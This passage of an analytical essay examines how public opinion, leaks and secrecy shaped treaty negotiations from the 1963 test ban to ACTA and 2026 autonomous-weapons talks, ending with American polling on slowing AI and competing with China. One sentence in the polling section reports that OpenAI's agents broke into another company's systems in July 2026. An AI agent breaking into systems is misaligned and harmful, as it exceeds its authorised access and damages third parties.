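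These results are good evidence that politicians respond to public opinion under favourable conditions, but those conditions are rare in treaty-making. In the Israeli scenario, more than 75 per cent of voters held the same view, the media covered the crisis extensively and citizens were demonstrating. The security services were also divided, so politicians could side with the public without defying the experts. A treaty usually takes years to negotiate and involves technical questions that most people have not considered. It also requires another government's consent, whereas a leader can order an air strike alone. The experiments therefore suggest that a vocal majority can change what a leader wants to do, but they do not show that it can help the leader secure an agreement.

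Politicians can also misjudge what the public wants. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared surveys of 4,852 foreign policy leaders with surveys of 13,687 other Americans, taken between 2004 and 2024. The leaders consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. A president who makes this mistake may never propose an agreement that voters would have accepted, and a study of treaty votes would miss that agreement because it never came to a vote.

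### Fallout and the test-ban treaty of 1963

Nuclear testing gave millions of people a personal reason to care about arms control. On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was more than twice as powerful as the bomb's designers had expected, and radioactive fallout landed on Marshall Islanders and on a Japanese fishing boat. One of the boat's crew died. Scientists then learned that strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, was passing from grass to cows to milk and collecting in children's bones. From 1958, researchers in St Louis gathered baby teeth from local families and found that the amount of strontium-90 in them had risen.

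In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling took a petition against nuclear testing from more than 9,000 scientists to the United Nations. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended their tests late that year, partly because of criticism of this kind. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed. That November, tens of thousands of American women marched or stopped work in protest under the name Women Strike for Peace. Majorities of Americans had earlier favoured a halt by both sides, but most supported their own government's new tests in 1962. Fear of fallout thus made people want an agreement, but not enough to accept restraint by one side alone.

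Kennedy pursued a nuclear test ban again after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, he announced new talks in Moscow and promised not to test in the atmosphere unless other countries did. The public hardly reacted. In the following week, the White House received 896 letters about the speech and more than 28,000 about a bill on freight rates.

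The talks in Moscow took less than two weeks in July. Both governments had earlier discussed a ban on all tests but disagreed about inspections, which would have helped tell underground explosions from earthquakes. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. The two governments therefore banned all tests except underground ones. This removed most of the fallout, which was what the public feared, and let both countries continue to develop weapons.

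Kennedy then had to win over the Senate. He explained the treaty on television on 26 July and spoke of children with cancer and leukaemia. At the start of August, letters to Congress were about 15 to 1 against the treaty. Kennedy met Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and anti-nuclear campaigner who had carried messages between him and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Cousins and others organised a campaign of advertisements and endorsements from business leaders, scientists, clergy and trade unions. By the end of the month, letters were about 3 to 1 against. Polls by Louis Harris found that public support rose from a little over half in July to about 80 per cent in September.

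Letters to Congress never turned in Kennedy's favour, even when most people supported the treaty. People who write them tend to feel strongly, and the treaty's opponents evidently felt more strongly than its supporters. A senator who judged opinion by his post would have voted no, but the polls gave him a reason to discount the letters.

The support of specialists mattered too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff backed the treaty on condition that the government kept up a large programme of underground tests, maintained its weapons laboratories, stayed ready to resume testing in the atmosphere and improved its ability to detect Soviet tests. Kennedy agreed, and put his assurances in a letter that the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, read to the Senate. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

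Public pressure alone probably does not explain the test ban treaty. Kennedy wanted a treaty before the polls moved, and he led opinion more than he followed it. Khrushchev had his own reasons, including a bitter quarrel with China. Both governments had just completed large series of tests in the atmosphere, and both hoped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Years of protest about fallout gave Kennedy a popular argument for the treaty, and they help to explain why the two sides banned the tests that produced most of the fallout. Most of the protest ended once the fallout stopped. After the treaty, the United States carried out more tests, all underground, than it had before.

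### The freeze movement and the INF treaty

Protesters in the early 1980s faced a president who seemed much less sympathetic. Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981 intending to build up American forces before negotiating seriously. NATO was preparing to deploy 572 American missiles in western Europe, within range of the Soviet Union, in response to new Soviet missiles aimed at Europe. When NATO approved the plan in 1979, it also promised to seek talks on limiting such weapons. In October 1981, about 300,000 people demonstrated in Bonn against the missiles.

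In the United States, activists called for a nuclear freeze, a halt by both superpowers to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Up to a million people gathered in New York on 12 June 1982. That November, voters in eight states approved freeze proposals. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate did not pass one.

Jeffrey Knopf argues in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that protest moved Reagan towards negotiation. In his account, a movement can affect policy by making a president worry about elections, strengthening its allies in Congress, and helping officials who already want to negotiate. The timing fits his account. In November 1981, a month after the Bonn demonstration, Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled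 its own. Talks opened before the end of the month. Reagan announced talks on long-range weapons in May 1982, as the freeze movement was spreading. In 1983, moderate members of Congress made their votes for the new MX missile conditional on greater flexibility in those talks.

The protesters did not win their own demands. The governments never agreed to a freeze, and the first American missiles arrived in Europe in November 1983. The Soviet delegation then walked out of the talks. Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze, lost 49 states to Reagan in the 1984 election. Pressure for disarmament may have encouraged a new arms programme, since some of Reagan's aides saw his missile-defence plan of March 1983 partly as an answer to the freeze movement.

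The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, when the anti-nuclear demonstrations were long past their peak. The treaty abolished all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The US Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5.

Changes in Soviet policy explain this timing better than protest does. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in March 1985, wanted to reduce military spending and improve relations with the West. In February 1987, he dropped his demand that any deal on these missiles also limit American missile defences, and he accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. Supporters of Reagan's policy add that Gorbachev would have had little reason to concede if NATO had given in to the protesters and cancelled its missiles.

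Reagan's own aims also mattered. He hated nuclear weapons and had talked of abolishing them before the freeze movement was large. He discussed abolition with Gorbachev at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, when no mass movement was pushing him to, and alarmed his allies and many of his advisers. The political scientist Beth Fischer argues that he had become more conciliatory by January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took power, because he had come to fear an accidental war.

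Knopf set out to explain why Reagan opened talks in 1981 and 1982, and his argument explains that better than it explains why they succeeded five years later. But the early talks did affect the final treaty. Many critics thought Reagan's officials had chosen the zero option because Moscow would refuse it. Once Reagan had made it his public position, he could hardly turn it down when Gorbachev accepted its main terms. This resembles an audience cost, although Reagan probably welcomed the deal anyway.

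### The campaign against autonomous weapons

Once someone switches on an autonomous weapon, it can select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restricts the rest.

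The campaign against autonomous weapons has broad support. Polls in many countries have found majorities against these weapons, and the UN secretary-general, the pope and the Red Cross have all called for binding rules. In October 2026, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations, a result that Stop Killer Robots celebrated in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The governments' votes don't measure how much their citizens cared about the issue.

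The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members have restricted mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. All 128 members must agree to any decision. In early September 2026, their experts reached consensus on the elements of a possible agreement but left open whether it should be binding. Campaigners then wanted the members' review conference in November to order a year of treaty negotiations (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting such negotiations.

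The conference ended early on 21 November without that order. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate". The members instead agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Government experts will develop the text and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A treaty remains possible, but any member can still block one in 2028.

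Russia did most of the obstructing, and its objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings. According to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, diplomats said the Americans tried to find wording that everyone could accept. The American delegation mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of such weapons that week, but would not commit to a binding treaty. China expressed support for a new protocol or was at least open to one.

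The positions of France and Germany are less clear. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which also relied on the Guardian, reports that both joined 50 states that called in October for a strict order to negotiate. But Antena 3 lists them among the countries that opposed a binding law in November. They may have changed position during the talks, or one of the summaries may be wrong.

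Public opinion had little influence on the governments that opposed negotiations on autonomous weapons. Russian voters cannot remove their president in a free election. American voters can, but no prominent candidate has made autonomous weapons a major issue, and the administration did not need a vote in Congress to refuse to negotiate. Rivalry is a more direct explanation for the governments' opposition. The leading developers of these weapons want freedom to build them, and each has reason to fear that an adversary would cheat. Cheating would be harder to detect than it was under the 1987 missile treaty, when inspectors could count missiles, because a software change can turn a weapon that waits for human approval into one that does not.

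### When pressure has worked

| | Test ban, 1963 | INF treaty, 1987 | Autonomous weapons, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What worried the public | Fallout in food and children's bones | New missiles in their own countries | Use on battlefields, mostly abroad |
| Governments whose consent the talks needed | Three | Two | 128 |
| Position of the main military powers | The three negotiators wanted a partial ban | Both wanted a deal by 1987 | Russia, the United States and Israel opposed binding rules |
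| What armed forces could keep | Underground tests | Long-range, air-launched and sea-launched missiles | Not yet settled |

In the two successful cases, people feared a danger that could affect them directly, and they could put pressure on a government that had to act. Parents in St Louis could vote in American elections. Protesters in Bonn could not vote against Reagan, but he needed their government's permission to station missiles in their country. The campaign against autonomous weapons is supported most firmly by governments such as Austria's and Mexico's, but Russia and the United States do not need their consent to build these weapons.

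Pressure also worked best when leaders already had some reason to agree, and when the armed forces could give up one thing and keep another they valued more. Neither Kennedy nor Reagan had to choose between the protesters and his generals for long, because the final terms were acceptable to most people in both groups. In 2026 the American and Russian governments did not want a binding treaty, and no campaign had yet made refusal politically damaging for them.

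Supporters of a ban can still negotiate a treaty without the countries that oppose it. Campaigners and friendly governments did this outside the consensus forum for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, began to withdraw from the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons made in the same way could bind the hundred or so states that want one, but probably not the countries that build most of the weapons.

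## What do press coverage, leaks and secrecy do to a negotiation?

People can campaign for or against the terms of an agreement only if they know them. Governments usually keep the terms secret until they have finished bargaining, and most diplomats think this makes agreement easier. Critics reply that secrecy lets officials sign bad agreements. Both may be right. Publicity brings opponents into the argument, tempts negotiators to posture for their own side, and can harden public expectations before the governments have settled anything. But it also lets outsiders spot a bad bargain while there is still time to change it.

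### Why watched negotiators make harder demands

*Open-door or closed-door?* (2004), by the political scientist David Stasavage, argues that public bargaining encourages posturing because constituents are unsure whether their negotiator shares their aims. If they can watch the talks, they judge him by what he demands. To win their trust, he has a reason to demand more than he thinks wise, and the talks fail more often. If constituents see only the result, they cannot tell whether a modest deal came from a weak negotiator or a stubborn foreign government, so a sensible concession damages their trust in him less.

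Suppose that a moderate opening demand always produces a deal. A tough one produces the same deal half the time, after some resistance, and otherwise ends the talks. The deal is worth 6 points to a loyal negotiator, who values it as his constituents do, and 12 to a soft one, who is too eager to agree. A reputation for loyalty is worth 4 points to either. When constituents watch the talks, each negotiator can expect the following:

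| Opening demand | Loyal negotiator | Soft negotiator |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 6 | 12 |
| Tough | 3 + 4 = 7 | 6 + 4 = 10 |

In public, the loyal negotiator makes the tough demand to prove his loyalty, and half of his negotiations collapse. The soft negotiator opens moderately, so his constituents can tell that he is soft. Behind closed doors, a tough demand can improve a negotiator's reputation only if the talks break down, because constituents cannot tell from a deal how he opened. Talks break down half the time after a tough demand, so the demand gains him at most 2 points on average, and the loyal negotiator loses 3 by making it. Both negotiators therefore open moderately and get the deal, but their constituents do not learn which one is soft.

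That ignorance could hurt constituents later. If a soft negotiator would give away 10 points in the next talks, and constituents could prevent this by replacing him, they would gain more than they lost from openness whenever they thought the chance that he was soft was above about 23 per cent. Secrecy therefore suits a public that trusts its negotiators, but such trust is hard to achieve in a country where each party suspects the other of weakness towards the adversary.

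Negotiators may also want to look skilful. *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* models negotiators who differ in how well they can judge what the other side will accept, and predicts that the less able ones will bargain more aggressively when their employers are watching. An earlier model, in *Open- versus closed-door negotiations*, also predicts more aggressive bargaining, but with a better result. If constituents can end open talks after a rejected offer, the foreign government has more to lose by rejecting one, so it accepts more readily. This is the tied-hands argument again, and it holds only if the foreign government believes that constituents would end the talks.

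Some evidence suggests that officials behave differently in front of an audience. In 1993, the committee that sets American interest rates agreed to publish transcripts of its meetings after five years. Stasavage and the economist Ellen Meade found that members then voiced less dissent. Other economists found that less experienced members also prepared more thoroughly. Because these officials became more cautious rather than more aggressive, the case is better evidence that officials play to an audience than that an audience leads them to make tougher demands.

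Officials can also avoid publicity by talking outside the formal meeting. *Negotiating with your mouth full* (Kleine and Huntington, 2024) studied meetings of ministers in the Council of the European Union from 1990 to 2019. As the formal sessions became more open, ministers took more breaks in which no minutes were kept, especially at lunch, and often used them to discuss controversial subjects. They did this more when they had reason to fear hostile campaigns at home, notably from Eurosceptics. These are correlations, but they suggest that rules on openness can move difficult bargaining out of the meetings the public can watch.

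### Who leaks, and what follows

Someone who leaks a draft chooses which opponents to alert and when. Castle and Pelc (2019), in *The Causes and Effects of Leaks in International Negotiations*, collected 120 leaks from trade negotiations between 2006 and 2015. They asked whether people leak to push governments into more ambitious commitments or to make them back away from those already offered. Most leaks appeared to serve people who wanted weaker commitments.

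Leaks increased over the period, and most seem to have come from the European Union. They were more common when the average European party was more opposed to economic liberalisation, and they clustered around new kinds of legal provision. Nearly every provision of an AI agreement would be new, so the same pattern would make leaks likely. However, far fewer people would see the text of an agreement between Washington and Beijing than the text of one involving all the EU's members.

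To measure the effect of leaks, Castle and Pelc examined press coverage and officials' internal messages after one leak from the EU's trade talks with Canada. Fox reported in *What the leaked EU-Canada trade paper means for TTIP* that the German broadcaster ARD published 520 pages of the draft in 2014, after almost five years of talks. Castle and Pelc found that the text drew more negative coverage when it was leaked than when the governments officially released it. Because the text was the same, the difference can't be due to leaked documents containing worse terms. But a leak usually comes first, when the contents are still news, so the order of publication may explain part of the difference.

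Leaks also expose drafts governments never meant to keep. In May 2016, Greenpeace published papers from talks on a trade agreement between the EU and the United States. Officials in Brussels complained that readers were mistaking negotiating positions for agreed terms, according to press reports collected by Statewatch (2016). The EU's chief negotiator said that the European positions were already well known but that the American ones were not necessarily. The EU had less to lose from the leak because it had already published its positions. But once the public has seen an opening position, any later concession looks like a defeat, even if the negotiators always expected to make it.

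### The case for openness

Secret negotiations are rarely closed to everyone outside government. The governments negotiating the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among 12 countries including the United States and Japan, promised to keep their negotiating documents classified until four years after the agreement took effect or the talks ended, according to *Spotlight on Trade Talks After WikiLeaks Disclosure* (2013). But industry advisers were in regular contact with the American negotiators. Intellectual Property Watch obtained some 400 pages of emails between them under the Freedom of Information Act and drew on them in *Confidential USTR Emails Show Close Industry Involvement In TPP Negotiations* (2015). By then Congress was debating whether to limit itself to a yes-or-no vote on an agreement whose text the public knew only from leaks.

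Consulting companies can improve a draft agreement, because they know how their industry works. But negotiators who hear only from companies may mistake industry approval for public approval. On an AI agreement, developers and chipmakers would be the obvious advisers, and secrecy would exclude both people who wanted stricter limits and people who wanted none.

Secrecy can also make people like an agreement less, whatever is in it. In July 2017, researchers asked 2,575 people on a representative German panel to rate an imaginary agreement between the EU and Australia, on either trade or the environment. Everyone who rated the same kind of agreement read the same account of its likely benefits and drawbacks. Some also read that the public had been able to follow every proposal online, and others that the results appeared only after the talks had ended. The shares giving a favourable rating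 were roughly these:

| Agreement | Told nothing about the talks | Open talks | Secret talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 44% | 56% | 36% |
| Environment | 76% | 76% | 57% |

The experiment's "secret" version described what most governments normally do. Secrecy lowered ratings of the agreement about as much among people who said they gained from globalisation as among those who did not. The effect on a real agreement would probably be smaller, because participants in the experiment read no defence of secrecy and were not told any party leader's opinion.

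In *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, Myrick (2023) gave American adults several reasons for negotiating in secret. They generally disliked secrecy, but were more willing to accept it if it protected sensitive information or made agreement more likely. They were less willing if the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. A government may find these reasons hard to separate, since avoiding criticism at home is one of the main ways secrecy makes agreement more likely.

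Openness may also make a bargain fairer. *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, a laboratory experiment by Agranov and Tergiman, found that participants who had to compete used private messages to seek favours from whoever held power. When all messages were public, participants competed less and divided the gains more equally. However, they were bargaining for themselves and had no constituents to impress.

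### Wilson's open covenants

In January 1918, Woodrow Wilson called for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at." The Bolsheviks had recently published secret treaties that divided enemy territory among Russia and its allies, and Wilson wanted to show that the United States was fighting for something better. Within months he explained that he meant to rule out secret agreements, not private discussions.

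Hundreds of journalists came to Paris for the peace conference in January 1919, but they could attend only the full sessions, which decided little. The leading delegates bargained privately in the Council of Ten. When its discussions leaked to the French press, Wilson and the leaders of Britain, France and Italy began meeting in a smaller group, the Council of Four.

Wilson appealed to the public once during the bargaining, with poor results. Italy claimed the Adriatic port of Fiume, and on 23 April he published a statement rejecting the claim, in effect bypassing the Italian prime minister, Vittorio Orlando, to address Italians directly. Orlando left for Rome, where crowds cheered him and parliament gave him a vote of confidence by 382 to 40. That reception left him less able to make concessions, and the dispute was still unresolved when he returned to Paris in May.

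Publishing a draft was more useful, because it showed Wilson what the Senate objected to while he could still change the text. In February, he had released the proposed covenant of the League of Nations. In early March, 39 senators and senators-elect, more than the 33 needed to defeat a treaty, declared that they could not accept it as it stood. Wilson resented the declaration, but he went back to Paris and obtained some of the changes critics wanted, including a right to leave the League and protection for the Monroe Doctrine, the American claim to keep European powers out of the western hemisphere. Asking for these changes gave the other leaders an opportunity to seek concessions in return.

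Wilson wasted part of this advantage once the leaders had agreed the terms. The Allies gave Germany the full text on 7 May, but Wilson would not give it to the Senate. Senator William Borah, who opposed the treaty, got a copy from a newspaper and had it printed in the *Congressional Record* in June. Withholding the text could no longer help Wilson bargain with Germany, and it offended senators whose votes he needed.

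Wilson's tour of the country began on 3 September. He gave about 40 speeches in three weeks before he collapsed, and he had a severe stroke soon afterwards. Opponents held their own rallies, and hardly any senators changed their minds. In the final vote, in March 1920, the Treaty of Versailles with reservations won by 49 to 35, seven votes short of two-thirds. Twenty-three of the votes against came from Democrats, most of whom were following Wilson's instruction to reject the reservations. The defeat is therefore poor evidence that publicity ruins treaties. Wilson also appealed to the public when the text was finished and he had decided not to compromise. Even a successful tour would have had to change senators' minds on terms that many had already rejected.

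### Kissinger's secret channel

In 1970 the official talks on strategic arms were stuck. The Soviet Union wanted a separate treaty on missile defences, and the United States wanted to limit offensive missiles at the same time. From January 1971, Henry Kissinger discussed a compromise privately with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. On 20 May, the two governments announced that they would concentrate on missile defences that year and agree some measures on offensive weapons alongside them. Gerard Smith, who led the official American delegation, learned about the private talks only shortly before the announcement.

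The channel let both men explore offers without defending each one to their generals, their allies or the press. Kissinger could also link the arms talks to other issues, including an agreement on Berlin and a summit. If an idea failed, nobody had to explain why the government had dropped it.

Kissinger was working without most of the specialists on the delegation. The May compromise left open whether the limits would cover missiles on submarines, and he had told Dobrynin that Washington could accept either answer. The Joint Chiefs wanted them covered. Moscow agreed in spring 1972, but in return it got a high ceiling of 62 modern submarines with 950 missiles, against 44 with 710 for the United States. Those figures added to Senator Jackson's complaint that the agreement was unequal.

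Smith later argued that the delegation could have done better. But he had reason to resent how Kissinger had treated him, and the Soviet Union was building submarines so fast that any negotiator would have struggled to get a low ceiling. He is more convincing on the submarine question, because specialists would probably have raised it at the start.

The talks also survived a serious leak. In July 1971, the *New York Times* published details of the American negotiating position. Nixon was furious and ordered lie-detector tests for officials, but both governments still wanted a deal, and he and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the agreements the following May. Although the bargaining had been secret, Nixon published the terms before Congress voted on them.

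### The walk in the woods

Eleven years later, two negotiators tried something similar without clear authority from their governments. Paul Nitze led the American delegation to the talks in Geneva on intermediate-range missiles, and Yuli Kvitsinsky led the Soviet one. On 16 July 1982, they went for a walk in the Jura mountains and worked out a package:

- Each side would have 75 launchers for intermediate-range missiles in Europe.
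- The American launchers would carry slower cruise missiles, and the United States would give up the Pershing II, a fast ballistic missile that worried Moscow.
- The Soviet Union would cut its SS-20 missiles in Europe to 75 launchers and freeze those in Asia at 90.

In Washington, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and his aide Richard Perle objected to giving up the Pershing II while the Soviet Union kept its own fast missiles. Reagan agreed with them. At the end of September, Kvitsinsky told Nitze that Moscow had also rejected the package and did not want to continue the private channel. It remains unclear how seriously Soviet leaders had considered the package.

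The press did not report the formula until January 1983, more than three months after both governments had rejected it, so exposure cannot have caused the rejection. In Washington, the objection came from insiders who had influence with the president. This supports the view that elites decide, at least in talks that the public does not know about.

Secrecy may even have made rejection easier. West Germany was due to host all the Pershing II missiles, but its chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, later complained that Washington had not consulted him about a compromise he would have supported. If the formula had become public in August 1982, when large protests were already taking place in Europe, Reagan would have had to explain to his allies why he was refusing it. That pressure might have led Washington to accept the formula, but there is little reason to think it would have persuaded Moscow.

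### ACTA and the European Parliament

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) would have set common rules for enforcing copyright, patents and trademarks. The EU, the United States, Japan and several other countries began formal talks in 2008 and kept the drafts secret. Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that critics alleged the music and film industries had seen more of the proposals than citizens had. Leaked drafts caused alarm about how the agreement would treat internet users and internet service providers.

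The European Parliament had just gained the power to reject agreements such as ACTA. In March 2010, it voted 633 to 13 for its *Resolution on the transparency and state of play* (2010), which reminded the European Commission of its legal duty to keep Parliament fully informed at every stage. The negotiators released a draft on 21 April (IRIS Merlin, 2010). According to BetaNews' *Europe says 'No' again to ACTA secrecy*, the draft appeared to confirm the leaks, including versions that would have made internet providers liable for their customers' copyright violations.

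The participants then softened the text, removing some of the provisions that had caused most alarm, and finished it in November 2010. The legal scholar Christina Angelopoulos reported that Parliament welcomed the changes that month, voting down a highly critical resolution and approving the latest draft with a few reservations. Up to that point, events supported the case for partial openness, since leaks had alerted Parliament, Parliament had demanded the text, and the negotiators had changed it.

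But the wider public had hardly noticed. In January 2012, US websites went dark to protest two American copyright bills, and a week later the EU and 22 of its members signed ACTA. Large demonstrations began in Poland and spread across Europe in February. The Polish government suspended ratification, and Germany delayed its signature. Citizens telephoned and emailed members of the European Parliament and sent them a petition with 2.8 million signatures from around the world, according to the Benton Institute's *European Parliament rejects ACTA*.

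Five parliamentary committees advised against ACTA (Jasserand 2012, *European Parliament*). The trade commissioner, Karel De Gucht, tried to persuade members to wait for an opinion from the EU's Court of Justice (EurActiv, *EU Parliament Rejects Anti-Piracy Treaty*), but they refused. Parliament could no longer ask for amendments, only approve or reject the agreement (Scoop 2012, *European Parliament Rejects ACTA*). On 4 July it rejected the agreement by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. David Martin, the member responsible for the file, said in a European Parliament press release that the text was too vague and could endanger citizens' liberties.

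The same Parliament, elected in 2009, had approved almost the same text 20 months earlier. The terms alone therefore cannot explain the reversal, and the most obvious change was in public attention. But the 2010 vote was not binding, so members had risked less by supporting the text, and lawyers had since had more time to find faults in it. Still, it is hard to imagine a defeat by 439 votes without the demonstrations. The case also fits Putnam's warning that people who join a dispute late may worry less about losing the agreement, since few of the protesters stood to lose anything if ACTA failed.

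Some of the people protesting against ACTA, an anti-piracy treaty, were angry about measures that the negotiators had already removed. Associated Press' *EU Parliament rejects ACTA anti-piracy treaty* (2012) reports that EU officials insisted the treaty would change nothing in European law. After years of secrecy, many people did not believe them. The public had formed its impression of ACTA from the leaked drafts, and the vague final text made that impression hard to correct.

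### When to open the doors

These cases suggest that publicity does the most damage while negotiators are still exploring possible trades. An official may suggest giving up one weapon to limit another without yet offering to do so, but if the press reports the idea, he may have to deny it or defend it too early. Orlando became less flexible after Wilson's public appeal, while Kissinger and Dobrynin could privately discuss terms they might later abandon.

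By the time there is a draft, negotiators need to hear from the people who must approve it. Wilson improved the League covenant after senators attacked it, and ACTA's negotiators softened their text after the European Parliament complained. Kissinger's trouble over submarines shows that negotiators need to consult specialists even earlier, though in confidence. Negotiators can get much of this advice by briefing legislators privately, but this also increases the number of people who can leak, and the people most likely to leak want weaker commitments.

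Ratification needs publicity more than any other stage. Legislators need time to study the final text, and voters who learn about it late will probably hear opponents' attacks first. A McGill University page (2017) introducing an opinion article co-signed by Pelc describes controversy at this stage as the counterpart of the privacy that negotiators needed to reach a deal. Negotiators who expect controversy have a reason to seek terms that most constituents will accept. This works only if the legislature has real power to reject the agreement, and it works badly if, as with ACTA, the first large public debate comes when nobody can change the text.

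Governments may also keep talks secret for reasons that have little to do with their own voters. *The Sound of Silence* examined 218 rounds of talks on American military bases abroad between 1939 and 1971 and found that leaders' control of information depended on their country's international power and strategic situation, even after allowing for domestic politics. In talks on AI, each government would want to hide how far its models and chips had advanced, even if its public favoured an agreement. Silence from the negotiators is therefore weak evidence that they fear opinion at home.

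What an AI agreement covers would also affect how long its negotiators could safely keep it private. A small group could privately settle a rule on nuclear launch decisions, as Nixon's and Brezhnev's representatives did with missiles. A cap on compute would bind companies, which would probably learn of it early and could tell the press. The closer precedent for a cap is ACTA, which the European Parliament rejected after earlier supporting it.

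## What do people want from an AI agreement?

Opponents of ACTA had a text to attack, even if some were thinking of an old draft. The United States and China have not published a draft agreement limiting AI, so pollsters have no text to ask people about. They ask instead about AI, China and regulation in general, and the answers are only an indirect guide to how the public would receive a deal.

### When an opinion limits a negotiator

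A majority in a poll constrains a government only if ignoring it would be costly. That depends on four things:

- Direction: whether more people favour the measure than oppose it.
- Salience: how much the issue weighs with people when they vote or judge a leader.
- Stability: whether people keep their view after hearing a good argument against it, for example that China would cheat.
- Votes: whether enough people would abandon a politician who did the opposite of what they wanted.

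People who care about AI will not necessarily vote based on it. A loyal Republican, for example, may care a great deal about AI and still vote for a Republican who disagrees with her about it.

Suppose 600 of every 1,000 voters in a state want an agreement with China and 250 do not. If 2 per cent of the supporters and 10 per cent of the opponents would vote on this issue alone, a senator who backs the agreement gains 12 votes and loses 25. She therefore has a reason to oppose an agreement her voters favour by more than two to one. Pollsters usually report how many people support or oppose an agreement, but seldom how many on each side would vote on that issue alone.

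Campaigners commission many of the polls on AI. These polls' samples can be as good as anyone's, but the campaigners choose the questions and don't have to publish results they dislike.

### Most Americans want AI to slow down

In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said its pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (8 October 2026). About 8 in 10 adults thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

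Polls have found more opposition to pausing AI development than to slowing it. In the four days to 20 September 2026, Reuters and Ipsos asked 1,277 adults whether slowing AI development would be good or bad. Fifty-five per cent said good and 13 per cent bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and the rest were unsure or did not answer. A few days earlier, Public First had polled 2,064 adults for Politico about a pause. Forty-eight per cent wanted one and 31 per cent wanted development to continue, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). "Pause" sounds more drastic than "slow down", and people may find it easier to say that development should continue than to call a slowdown bad.

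In Public First's poll, 22 per cent of all adults did not know, compared with 16 per cent of those who voted for the right in the 2024 presidential election and 13 per cent of those who voted for the left. People who voted for neither side must therefore have been much less sure, and many of them probably did not vote at all, so politicians have little to fear from them.

These polls were taken during or soon after a burst of publicity. In September the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, and Trump opposed it. Even so, 44 per cent of people on the right wanted a pause and 40 per cent did not, so they were not simply following their party's leaders. Trump's view may still have had some effect, since support for a pause was much higher on the left.

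As the news reports describe them, none of these questions specified who would slow down, so a person who likes the idea may be picturing the whole world or only a few companies in California.

### Staying ahead of China

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June. Forty-three per cent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. The share was 54 per cent among Republicans and 34 per cent among Democrats. Another 34 per cent of all respondents called it somewhat important, according to Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2026).

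When Reuters and Ipsos asked people to choose, 73 per cent said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23 per cent said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. A politician could truthfully claim that 77 per cent of Americans want their country to lead in AI, or that only 23 per cent put leading first.

Events between the two polls probably explain little of this difference. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, which may have made people more cautious. But Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* had reported a similar split the previous December, when 1,001 registered voters chose between a careful approach and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.

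| Poll | Question | Answers in favour of leading or competing |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How important is it for the United States to lead in AI? | 43% extremely or very important, 34% somewhat |
| AP-NORC, autumn 2026 | How important is competing with countries like China? | Slightly under half extremely or very important |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Is it more important to be safe and responsible or to stay ahead? | 23% |
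| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach, or rapid advancement to stay ahead? | About 20% |

In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, Americans on the whole wanted AI to slow down, but most also thought that the United States had to develop it faster than China. Many people evidently hold both views, which are compatible only if China slows down too, or if the American lead is large enough for the United States to give up some of it.

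The Reuters and Fox questions come closer to the real decision because an agreement would force people to choose. But they also make the choice easy, since few people object to developing AI safely. An opponent of a cap on compute would instead ask whether Americans should let China overtake them, and the answers would probably show less support for the cap.

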